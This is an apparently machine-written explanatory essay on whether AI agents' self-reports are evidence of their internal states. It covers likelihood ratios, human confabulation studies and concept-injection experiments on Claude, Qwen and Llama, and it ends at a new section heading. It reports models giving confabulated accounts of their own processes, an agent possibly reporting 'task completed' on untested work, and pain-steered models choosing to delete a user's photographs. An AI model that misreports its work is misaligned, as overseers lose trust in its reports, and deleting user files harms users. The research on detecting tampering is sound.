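# Are an AI agent's reports about its own internal state reliable evidence of that state?

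## What can an agent report about itself, and when is the report evidence?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, carries them out with software tools, and feeds the results back to the model until a task ends. Agents also produce text about themselves. A coding agent, for example, may say that it is unsure of a fix, or send its supervisor a status line every minute. Engineers, users and other agents act on such statements, so it matters whether they accurately describe the agent's state. A self-report is any output in which a model describes its own state, whether in prose, as a number or as a fixed tag. An internal state is a condition of the agent at a given moment. One can test the reliability of self-reports without settling whether AI systems have experiences.

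Suppose an agent is asked to fix a bug in a company's payroll software. During the run, it reports "I am 80% sure" about its diagnosis, "load: high" in a status line, and "task completed" at the end. Whether each report is true depends on a different fact.

"I am 80% sure" is a claim about probability, so no single run can refute it. To test it, someone has to collect many diagnoses given with "80%" attached and check whether about 80 in 100 were correct. "Load: high" describes the operating condition of the whole agent, such as how many requests are waiting or how many tool calls have failed in the last minute, which server logs record. "Task completed" is a claim about the payroll software, which someone can check by running the tests. If the tests failed, the signal would be false even if the numbers inside the network clearly encoded "finished".

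Much of the research concerns another kind of report, in which an agent says what its network is computing, such as "I detect an unexpected thought about bread". This agent gave no such report, and only someone with access to the network's internal numbers could check one.

The source of a status signal also matters. A status signal is a short, regularly emitted statement of an agent's condition. "Load: high" is a self-report if a model wrote it because it was instructed to write a status line, but a computed signal if a few lines of ordinary software generated it by counting waiting requests. A reader who sees only the tag cannot tell which it is.

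### From activations to words, and from words to actions

Language models, as the philosopher Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, describes them, are statistical models of how tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation) follow one another in text. The network turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds its own contribution. The intermediate numbers are the activations. From the last layer the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

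p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the sampling temperature, which the operator sets. A low T concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high T spreads it out. Ordinary program code then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Everything a model outputs about itself is produced by this same procedure, with no separate channel for self-description.

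Only text carries over from one turn of a conversation to the next. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) point out in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that a user could give one model's conversation history to a different model, which would continue as if it had been in the conversation all along.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, the code around the model that controls how it is called. The harness builds the prompt, processes the output, calls tools and keeps track of state, and it repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task ends. The agent's memory is largely text or files that the harness saves and inserts into later prompts. A model can therefore describe the load on its servers only if something in its input reflects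 that load. If the harness never passes on the load figures, a model that writes "load: high" is guessing from context.

Researchers use probes to compare a model's self-reports with its activations. To build a probe, they run the model on many labelled texts, record the activations, and fit a simple classifier that predicts the labels from them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), for example, uses a probe for whether a sentence describes an ethical violation, on examples such as telling a crying baby that she is loved, or that she is hated. A probe that works shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

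In activation steering, an experimenter adds a chosen vector v to a model's activations h, so that the network continues from h + αv, where α sets the strength. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, obtained a vector for "all caps" by recording a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracting its activations on a control prompt. In concept injection, the experimenter adds such a vector and then asks the model whether it detects anything unusual. The best of Anthropic's Claude models that Lindsey tested detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under favourable settings. That is far from reliable, but conversation with a model could not provide this kind of evidence.

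### Why fluent self-description proves little

Conversation alone can't show whether a model is introspecting, because models are trained on text in which a vast number of people describe their own thoughts, feelings and reasons. This text gives a model what Lindsey calls a "playbook" for acting like an introspective agent, whether or not it is one.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model produced six rhyming lines and then described six steps, from brainstorming and imagery through to revision. According to the last step, it read the poem aloud several times and adjusted the rhythm until it felt right, but it had no means of reading anything aloud. Other steps could be partly accurate. For example, the claim to have chosen a simple rhyme scheme could correspond to the way the first couplet influenced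 the tokens that came after it. Comșa and Shanahan consider that reading and still judge mimicry of human self-reports to be by far the most plausible explanation. The false step and the possibly true one are described with the same confidence, so a reader can't tell them apart from the wording alone.

This would be less of a worry if the original human reports were reliable. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gave psychologists reason to think that they often are not, at least when people explain their own choices. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon"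 and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Across eight such pairs, the memorised words doubled the frequency of the target answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but hardly ever cited them as a reason, saying instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a plausible account of oneself without access to the thing described.

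Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own judgments by applying everyday theories about what usually causes what. They supported this with a comparison that Nisbett had made with Nancy Bellows. Participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts about her, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and then stated how far each fact had swayed each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, estimated how such facts would influence a person. On ratings of intelligence, the participants' statements correlated 0.94 with the true effects, but the observers' estimates correlated 0.98, so the participants' accuracy did not require any special self-knowledge. On liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants'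 correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a verbal report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the one an observer would give from a general description of the situation.

The studies have limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson state themselves. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The results also do not show that people could never report such processes accurately. Adair and Spinner's *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called the review of earlier research selective and argued that the new data did not hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues by which participants pick up what an experimenter expects. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that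 the stocking case concerns the psychological causes of a decision, and that a person who is wrong about those causes may still introspect correctly on the deciding itself.

That last objection seems fair, and it limits how much of the stocking study applies to AI. An agent that outputs "I chose this tool because it is faster" is explaining its own choice, as the shoppers did. But a report such as "Load: high" names a condition without claiming a cause, so the study tells us little about it. The comparison with an observer, however, applies to every kind of self-report.

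### How much a report should change one's mind

The usual measure of how strongly a report supports the presence of a state is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report when the state is present divided by its probability when the state is absent. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds that the state was present before seeing the report by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

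posterior odds = prior odds × P(report | state present) / P(report | state absent)

In an invented example, a fault is present in 10% of an agent's runs. The agent reports the fault in 20% of the runs that have it and falsely reports it in 1% of the runs that don't. The likelihood ratio of a report is 0.20 / 0.01 = 20. The prior odds of a fault are 1 to 9, so a report raises them to 20 to 9, a probability of about 69% that the fault is present.

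Out of 1,000 runs, 100 have the fault, and the agent reports it in 20 of them. It also gives 9 false alarms in the other 900 runs, so 20 of its 29 reports are true. The agent is silent in the remaining 971 runs, 80 of which have the fault, so silence lowers the probability of a fault only from 10% to about 8%. The reports are useful even though the agent misses four faults in five, and treating silence as an all-clear would be a worse mistake than dismissing them.

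A signal that always reads "fine" would be right in 90% of these same runs. Its likelihood ratio is 1 because it is equally probable with and without the fault, so reading it gives no information about whether the fault is present. A high rate of correct reports therefore does not show that the reports are evidence.

The probability of a fault after a report depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate rises from 1% to 10%, the ratio drops from 20 to 2, and the probability is only around 18%. It also depends on how common the fault is. With the original ratio of 20 but a fault that occurs in only 1% of runs, a report brings the probability to about 17%, so most reports are false. An experiment that only counts how often the model reports a state when it is present cannot give the ratio, because it does not measure the false-alarm rate.

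The same arithmetic applies to "I am 80% sure". If a model outputs "80%" as often before wrong answers as before right ones, the ratio of that output is 1. A repeated report usually adds less evidence than the first, because the two ratios can be multiplied only if the reports' errors are independent given the state. A model that has misread a log once will probably misread it the same way when asked again.

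### What would make a report introspective

A likelihood ratio measures how well a signal has separated two conditions in the past. It doesn't show why the signal separated them, which matters when someone wants to rely on the signal in a new setting. Lindsey proposes four criteria for deciding whether a self-description demonstrates introspective awareness.

The description must be *accurate*. Models often fail this requirement, for example by claiming knowledge they lack or misdescribing the steps they use in a calculation.

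The report must be *grounded*, meaning that it depends causally on the state it describes. If the state had been different, the description would have been different too. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard network design for language models, because its developers trained it to output that sentence, not because it inspected its own architecture. In the terms of the last section, the report's likelihood ratio is 1, since the training would have produced the same words in a network of another design.

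*Internality* requires that the state influence the description inside the network, not through text the model has already produced. Suppose an experimenter steers a model toward some concept, and after a few sentences the model remarks that it keeps returning to the subject. The remark is accurate, and it is grounded because the model would not have made it without the steering. But anyone reading the transcript could have made the same remark, so it does not establish internality.

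The fourth criterion, *metacognitive representation*, is the hardest to pin down. It requires the network to register the presence of a thought before or during the report. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating the network so that it tends to produce the word "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", and the next word comes out as "love". The answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but nothing in the network registered the presence of a thought about love before that word. The experiments test for this registration indirectly, by asking the model whether it detects an unexpected thought. The pull toward "love" does not by itself produce the word "yes", so some further step has to turn that pull into a "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that this does not directly demonstrate a metacognitive representation.

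Other researchers have since designed experiments around these criteria. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) keeps the visible text fixed and either alters the hidden activations at a chosen position or leaves them alone. Each trial therefore has a known correct answer, either the altered position or "none", and nobody has to interpret free-form prose. Scoring the "none" trials separately gives the false-alarm rate, and varying the altered position tests whether the report changes to match.

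Singh and colleagues define a stronger sense of introspection, which has two conditions. The first is privileged access, which requires the report to depend on internal states beyond what can be inferred from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, which requires the report to come from representations *about* the network's ordinary, task-related representations. They argue that privileged access cannot be enough, because everything a language model does is a computation over its hidden activations. A model that labels a film review as positive is reading out its own internal state, but no one would describe that as introspecting on sentiment.

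Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations exceeds a threshold. The rule could detect tampering reliably, through a direct causal path, and behave like a real self-monitoring mechanism without representing the state as such. Accuracy therefore cannot settle whether second-order computation is occurring. They want experiments in which such a rule and real self-monitoring would produce different results and, ultimately, evidence about the network's internal organisation. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites the more pessimistic view that behavioural evidence may be unable in principle to establish that a state is a distinct object of second-order computation.

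The threshold rule is good evidence for someone who only wants to know whether the activations were altered, because it would have a high likelihood ratio wherever large activations and tampering go together. If something else, such as a strange prompt, also produces large activations, false alarms become more common and the old ratio no longer holds. A report can therefore be evidence without second-order representation, but what it responds to determines how far a ratio measured in one setting will hold in another.

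### The dispute over "lightweight" introspection

Researchers disagree about what should count as introspection. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) lists three positions: that it requires causal access to internal states, that it requires better access than a third party has, and that reliable self-modelling is enough.

Comșa and Shanahan defend a permissive definition of introspection, which they call lightweight. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. Their best argument is that the additional requirements in traditional definitions are doubtful even for humans. Older accounts held that a mind is directly present to itself and has special access to its own states. A substantial body of philosophy and psychology, including Nisbett and Wilson's article, denies this and holds that people infer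 their own states much as they infer other people's, by applying to themselves the theories they use to understand others. If that counts as introspection in a person, it is hard to see why it shouldn't count in a machine.

Comșa and Shanahan use the sampling temperature T as their example. It is a good choice because humans have no counterpart to it, so a model cannot simply copy human reports. The operator also sets T for each call, so the answer is not in the training data. And T enters the formula only after the network has computed its scores, so the network has no direct reading of it. When the researchers asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it mostly answered that it had none, and in some answers confused it with body temperature. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and to judge from that sentence whether its temperature was HIGH or LOW. With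 T at 0.5, the model wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered LOW. With T at 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered HIGH. The temperature shapes the style of the sentence, and the model infers its verdict from that style. Comșa and Shanahan present this as a conceptual illustration, not a measurement, and note that the verdicts are not always right.

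The example plainly fails Lindsey's internality criterion. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object to it with an analogy. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, shows him the thermometer when he wakes, and asks whether he has a fever. His answer is correct and causally linked to the fever, but he has not introspected. They propose instead that introspection must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. Self-reports are attractive because they might replace an outside evaluator, but they can't serve that purpose if the evaluator could do as well by reading the same text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) similarly distinguishes reports that depend on states hidden from outside observers from reports that rest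 on general inference from public evidence. In the temperature task, Song and colleagues found no advantage for the model reporting on itself.

Zakharova rejects the lightweight account with three arguments, each meant to work even if the previous one fails. She holds that introspection needs a persisting subject whose states are being reported. A conversation with a language model consists of separate processing events, possibly in different data centres, joined by a written record. She compares a model playing an introspective character to a novelist writing a character's diary, however rich the diary may be. Comșa and Shanahan had partly anticipated the objection about persistence. They elicited each report within a single response, which they treat as one operation of one entity. Zakharova allows that someone might defend a subject that lasts only a moment.

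Zakharova's strongest argument does not depend on the persisting subject. When people introspect, they can be wrong about whether what they feel is hunger, but it makes no sense for them to wonder whose hunger it is. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. The model's judgment about its temperature setting lacks this immunity because it rests on a piece of text, and the model could have reasoned the same way about a sentence from another system. As she observes, it therefore does make sense to ask, "Someone has a high temperature setting, but is it me?"

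Finally, she argues that the lightweight account is too broad. In a smart heating system, thermostats monitor every room, exchange readings, adjust the radiators and send updates to the owner's phone. The account would count this system as introspective because it monitors its own states, regulates itself and communicates the result, and that would make the term "introspection" useless.

Whether a system introspects is a separate question from whether its reports are evidence. Nobody thinks the heating system introspects, but its readings are excellent evidence of the temperature in the bedroom. A status signal can likewise fail every philosophical standard for introspection and still have a high likelihood ratio. Proponents and critics of the lightweight account could agree on this, since they disagree about what to call the process and what it implies about the system.

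Misidentification is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. Agents read long records that mix their own earlier outputs with those of tools, users and other agents. An agent that takes over a half-finished job may find a line in which its predecessor declared the tests passed, and report "task completed" because of it. That inference may be reasonable, but the report could still be wrong about whose work it describes or whether anyone has run the tests since. An experimenter can check for this by giving the model a log that a different model produced. If the model's self-description changes to fit that log, the model is describing the log rather than its own state.

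## Can a model tell when its activations have been changed?

Concept injection changes a model's activations without changing the text it reads, whereas giving it another model's log changes the text. If the model's report changes after an injection, an outside reader could not find the cause in the prompt.

### A concept-injection trial, step by step

The experimenter begins by finding a vector that stands for a concept. Lindsey took 50 words, among them "dust", "bread" and "secrecy", and for each one gave the model a prompt of the form "Tell me about bread". He recorded the activations h at one layer, on the last token before the reply, and subtracted their average over 100 other words:

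v(bread) = h(bread) − average of h over the 100 other words

The subtraction removes what all these prompts have in common, such as being a request for information, and leaves something closer to the concept of bread alone. The result is approximate, since the vector may also represent things the experimenter did not intend.

Lindsey injected concept vectors at layers spread evenly through the network, with strengths α of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Weak injections usually had no effect on the model's report. Strong ones disrupted the model. With a strong "dust" vector, it described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one, and at still higher strengths it often produced garbled text. The useful range lies in between and varies by concept.

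The researcher tells the model in the prompt that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half the trials. After a scripted "Ok" from the model, the researcher asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model writes its answer.

A second language model then scores the answer. To succeed, the tested model must answer coherently, say that it detects an injection, and name the concept or a close relative. It must not use the concept word before claiming the detection. This last rule excludes cases such as one "amphitheaters" trial, in which the model denied any injection, used the word in its next sentence and then corrected itself. By then it could have inferred the injection from its own output. The experimenter also runs control trials with the same prompt and no injection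 to measure false alarms.

### How often the Claude models succeeded

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the models Lindsey tested in 2025, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best setting, a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Each setting had 50 trials, so 20% is about ten successes. In most failures, the model simply denied detecting anything, but in some of these the injection still affected its answer. With "ocean" injected, for example, the model said it detected nothing and then added that the ocean remained calm.

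For the production models, Lindsey reports no false alarms in 100 control trials. That doesn't mean the false-alarm rate is zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the usual 95% upper bound:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no false alarms in 100 control trials, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 3.0%. If the 20% detection rate is accurate, the likelihood ratio of a successful report is therefore at least 0.20 / 0.03, or about 7. In the laboratory, where half the trials have an injection, a ratio of 7 raises the probability of an injection from 50% to about 87%. If someone tampered with one conversation in 1,000, the same ratio would raise the probability of tampering only to about 0.7%. The true ratio may be far higher, but showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 control trials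 without a false alarm.

The low false-alarm rate also depends on how developers trained the model. Lindsey tested "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, and some of them often reported injections that had not happened. Models that had only the initial training on text also had fairly high false-alarm rates, and none of them had more successes than false alarms.

In another experiment with the same vectors, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. A judge matched the named word to a list of ten, so chance was 10%. All the models scored well above chance on both tasks, and the two Opus models did best. The injection had therefore not simply replaced the text the model was reading. But the Opus models' scores fell substantially when they were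 no longer told to answer immediately. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) adapts the question to models that read images, asking them to name the main object in a picture and, separately, any injected concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but filled in the answer himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. When he injected the "bread" vector over the earlier sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word had appeared did not have this effect, so the model's answer depended on activations from before the word, not only on a fresh reading of the transcript. Its claim to have intended the word was grounded in an internal state but still false,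 because Lindsey had supplied the word in every trial.

Lindsey also tested whether models can change their activations on instruction. He asked a model to write a given sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while not thinking about them, and measured how closely its activations aligned with the "aquariums" vector. The alignment was stronger when the model was told to think about aquariums, but it often exceeded the baseline even when the model was told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as the instruction. In Opus 4.1 the extra signal had faded by the last layer, so the written sentence was unaffected. The experiment tests control over activations rather than the ability to report them, and Lindsey allows that this control may not require introspective awareness.

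### Detecting a change without identifying it

To succeed in Lindsey's main test, a model must say both that something was injected and what it was. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, scored these separately for two large models with publicly available weights, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 more. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected the injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent answers, and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. Correct naming never rose above 13.9% in Qwen or 12.9% in Llama, even though the scoring accepted loosely related words.

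| Model | Highest rate with injection | False alarms in control trials | 95% upper bound on false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | about 20%, concept named | 0 of 100 | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7%, any detection | 0 of 50 | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9%, any detection | 0 of 30 | 9.5% |

This evidence includes few control trials. Lederman and Mahowald ran 61,575 injection trials on Qwen in their main experiment but only 30 without an injection. Qwen's detection rate is much higher than Opus 4.1's, but these figures put the lower bound on its likelihood ratio at about 6, slightly below the bound for Opus 4.1.

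The wrong guesses are more revealing than the rates. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, one would expect near misses, such as "ice" for "snow". Instead, they tended to guess concrete, pleasant and common words, whatever the experimenters had injected. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Qwen's use of "apple" as a default word may be part of the explanation, since it gave "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "name a word" without any injection. But Llama did not show this default, and Lederman and Mahowald leave open why the models guessed "apple" so often.

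They then tried to change detection and naming independently. In one version, they replaced the model's scripted "Ok" with the concept word itself, so the model could read the answer. This raised Qwen's correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points but its detection by at most 11.4. The word caused no false alarms in either model when nothing was injected, so reading an odd word was not enough to make them claim an injection. In another version, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers.

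The timing of the guesses supports the same conclusion. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer. Correct ones appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words for injections at layer 35. The model seems to say "yes" early and then write the most available word, unless continued steering makes it write a different one. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people respond to something real in their own processing and then make up what it was.

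"Content-agnostic" may still be too strong a term for the detection step. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be much larger before the model reported anything, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. The vector's content therefore seems to influence whether the model reports an injection, even when the model can't identify that content. The two parts of a model's report need separate likelihood ratios. Qwen's claim that something was injected is moderate evidence of an injection, but the word "apple" after it is almost no evidence of what was injected.

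### Does injection just push the model towards "yes"?

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested this in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the model's scores for the tokens "YES" and "NO" before conversion to probabilities. They injected a concept while the model read a sentence and asked whether it had detected a thought there. They then repeated the same injections with questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

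The strongest injection at the first layer raised "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19 points on the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 on the control questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999 and differed by an average of −0.01. Accuracy in the best case had appeared to be 97.3% on the question about injections alone, but this counted any rise in "YES" as correct, from a baseline where "NO" led by 3.96 points. A rise of 3.19 leaves "NO" ahead on average, so the model would mostly still have denied the injection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found the same general shift toward "YES" in small open models and adds that it may not occur in larger ones.

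The larger models behave differently. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 twenty unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, and the injections that worked in his main test produced no extra "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald asked each of their models the same questions in 15,000 trials with injections. Of the questions Qwen normally answered "no", only one got a "yes" more than 3% of the time: whether it had a special interest in fruits, at 22.7%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a study of open models, also reports no false alarms across varied prompts, and it presents evidence against a simple linear link between the injected vectors and "yes" answers.

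Injection might also make the model less certain of everything, raising the entropy of its output probabilities by spreading them more evenly over the possible answers. A model that normally answers "no" would then say "yes" more often, even without detecting the injection. The unrelated questions test for this too, but only if the model's usual "no" is about as firm on them as on the question about injection. A model may be surer that penguins don't live at the North Pole than that nobody has altered its activations, and the same loss of certainty would then affect the second answer more.

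Lederman and Mahowald have better evidence on this point. They measured the probability of "yes" relative to "no" at successive layers. Greater uncertainty should have raised this ratio on the unrelated questions, but in most layers the injection left it at or below its normal level. The ratio did rise on the question about injected thoughts, even in trials where the model finally answered "no".

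Their closer controls kept the wording of the test, including the statement that half the trials are controls, but changed what it asked about. At layer 30 and the highest strength, in 29% of trials Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Both rates are lower than the rate for injected thoughts at the same layer, but they suggest that a considerable part of the effect comes from combining an injection with this style of question.

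Lederman and Mahowald also showed the model a transcript of a different model taking the test and asked whether anyone had injected a thought into that one. The model had no evidence about this, yet at many layers it said "yes" as often as it did about itself. At some early layers it said "yes" far more often about itself, which they first took as a sign of direct access. They later dropped that interpretation because the prompt about the other model was much longer, and when they wrote an equally long prompt about the model itself, "yes" answers became rare there too. A short prompt about another model produced many more false claims, though often still fewer than the original question. Because the effect depends so much on prompt length, it is hard to treat it as a stable ability to monitor oneself.

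Even if an injection only makes a model more likely to say "yes", that answer could help someone detect tampering, provided the model reliably says "no" otherwise. The operator could learn just as much from an unrelated question that the model normally answers "no". But the "yes" would then be an effect of the injection, not a description of the model's state.

### Does injection just make the model say the word?

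As in Lindsey's "love" example, a model may name the injected concept only because steering has made the word more probable. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. The evaluators wrote the beginning of the answer, including the claim to detect an injected thought, and looked only at the next word. The injected concept was the top prediction for 49 of 101 concepts in Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 in Nemotron. Without injection, the concept "lightning" ranked 18,967th in Mamba-3 and 25,338th in Nemotron. The paper states that this does not establish spontaneous detection.

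Lindsey excludes many such cases by requiring that the model not say the word before it claims a detection. But a model inclined to talk about bread might still say "yes" because that is the easiest way to bring bread into the conversation. To test this, Lindsey asked the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could bring up bread after either answer. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials, close to the original 20%. This inclination is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest contribution. The "apple" answers are also hard to explain this way, since the models claimed a detection but then didn't say the word that the injection favoured.

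### Does the model detect the injection, or only that something is odd?

In Lindsey's trials, the model's state was unusual exactly when someone had altered its activations, so we can't tell from the results whether its reports depend on the alteration or on the unusual state. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding what they call a gaslight condition. Before the usual prompt, they told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. This makes the model's state unusual through ordinary text, without directly altering its activations.

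Singh and colleagues first offered the models two answers, an injected thought or no intervention. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with very few false alarms on normal trials and a fair number of correct detections. Both also often classified the gaslight trials as injections, partly because neither answer described a manipulated prompt well. They therefore added a third answer, manipulation through the text. With three answers, Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance and favoured the injection answer, while Qwen3-32B mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two answers and also failed with three. Under other wordings too, any model that passed the two-answer test failed the three-answer one.

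One reply is that detecting an unusual internal state is a limited form of access. An ordinary injection trial uses the same prompt as the control, so a correct "yes" must depend on the activations. For this reason, Singh and colleagues accept that the test meets their condition of privileged access. Lindsey's definition also allows for a network that registers just one property of a thought, such as that it was unusual in the context. Similarly, a person who feels that something is wrong but can't say what still has some information about their own condition.

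This reply seems right, but it supports a weaker claim than the model's own report makes. A model that says "I detect an injected thought" is naming a cause, and the models Singh and colleagues tested could not tell that cause from an odd instruction. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on the setting. It may be high when the prompts are plain and identical, and much lower for an agent that reads strange or manipulative text all day. We don't know whether Opus 4.1 would do better, because outsiders can't alter its activations. It did keep injected words apart from a sentence it was reading, which is encouraging, but Lindsey did not ask it which of the two had made its state unusual. Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach models to tell an injected thought from an odd instruction.

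### Judging which injection is stronger

Hahami and colleagues found no sign of detection in Llama 3.1 8B with yes-or-no questions, but the model did well when it had to compare two injections. They injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which sentence had the stronger injected thought. They swapped the strengths and asked again, so that a preference for the first or second sentence would cancel out. A general push towards "yes" can't improve the score, because the model has to choose between "1" and "2".

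With strengths of 3 and 7 at layer 3, the model chose correctly 83% of the time, against 50% by chance. With strengths of 2 and 6 it reached 73%, and it did worse on pairs that were closer together. For injections from layer 15 onwards, accuracy averaged 47%, no better than guessing. The model could also pick out which of ten sentences contained an injection, but again only when the injection was in an early layer.

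These results show that information about the size of a disturbance can affect the model's answer. They don't show that the model would volunteer that information, because the question stated that both sentences contained an injected thought and the researchers compared only the scores for the two permitted answers. Also, a layer near the input mostly represents the words being read, so the model might be responding more to a sentence that had become harder to read than to a change in its "thoughts".

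### Injected pain states that models do not report

Most injected concepts are arbitrary words that have nothing to do with how the model is functioning. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) instead used a state that affects the model's behavior. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had published a direction in the activations of open models that separates descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. They called it the "pain direction" because they built it from these descriptions, whether or not the network feels anything. Adding it made their specially trained models much more likely to take harmful actions, such as deleting a user's photographs.

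Ferrara added the pain direction while models read a neutral task and wrote an answer, then asked in a new turn what, if anything, had changed. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B. He also tested both Qwen models with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to stop them from denying that they have feelings. For comparison, he used sham runs with nothing added, sadness and fear directions, and random directions scaled to disrupt the output as much as the pain direction did.

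An injection changes the answer the model writes, and the model might infer its condition by reading that answer. Ferrara's most important control was therefore to request every report twice, once with the direction applied again to the earlier text and once with the altered text alone and no injection. Only the difference between the two reports counts as information from the internal state.

Adding the pain direction made almost no difference to how often the models named pain. The smaller models were tested with three wordings at four strengths, which gave 36 combinations of 120 trials each. In 35 of these, the model never named pain, which by the formula above limits the true rate in each to about 2.5%. In the exception, Llama named pain in 4 trials, but it also did so in 3 with the text alone. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials with the pain direction, a total that includes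 runs with and without the adapter. Without the adapter, it said that nothing had changed in all 17,640 of its reports, including those from sham runs, so that answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.

The injected state was still present when the model was asked about it. A probe of the activations just before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% when only the altered text remained. After training, the models Ferrara tested could also report the injected state on new tasks. The state affected actions too. Ferrara gave Qwen2.5-32B a choice between deleting the user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp. It chose deletion at least 80% of the time with the pain direction added, and at most 29% of the time with the sadness direction added.

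Ferrara tested whether the models would answer differently if the state was still active when he asked, by leaving the direction on through the question and the answer. At about the strength used in the original work, no version named pain in more than 1.9% of trials. At a higher strength, Llama named it in 37.8%, but under the same steering it also found pain in 38.3% of neutral passages that it was told someone else had written. The injection had affected all its judgments about emotion, including those about itself. For sadness and fear, the gap between self-reports and judgments of neutral text was larger. Under the fear direction at that higher strength, for example, Qwen2.5-7B named fear in 37.2% of reports about itself and in 7.5% of its judgments of the neutral passage.

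"Pain" may be a poor name for what the direction does to these models. When Llama completed sentences ending in "I feel", the direction produced words such as "guilty" and "stupid", but none for physical pain. A model in a state closer to self-reproach might reasonably not choose "pain" from a list. A poor label can't explain why the models so rarely reported any change at all, and Ferrara got the same result for pain when the models answered in their own words and when the questions didn't offer "nothing" as an answer. All these models are much smaller than Claude Opus 4.1, so the result doesn't show that the most capable models would also fail to report a change.

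### From injected states to natural ones

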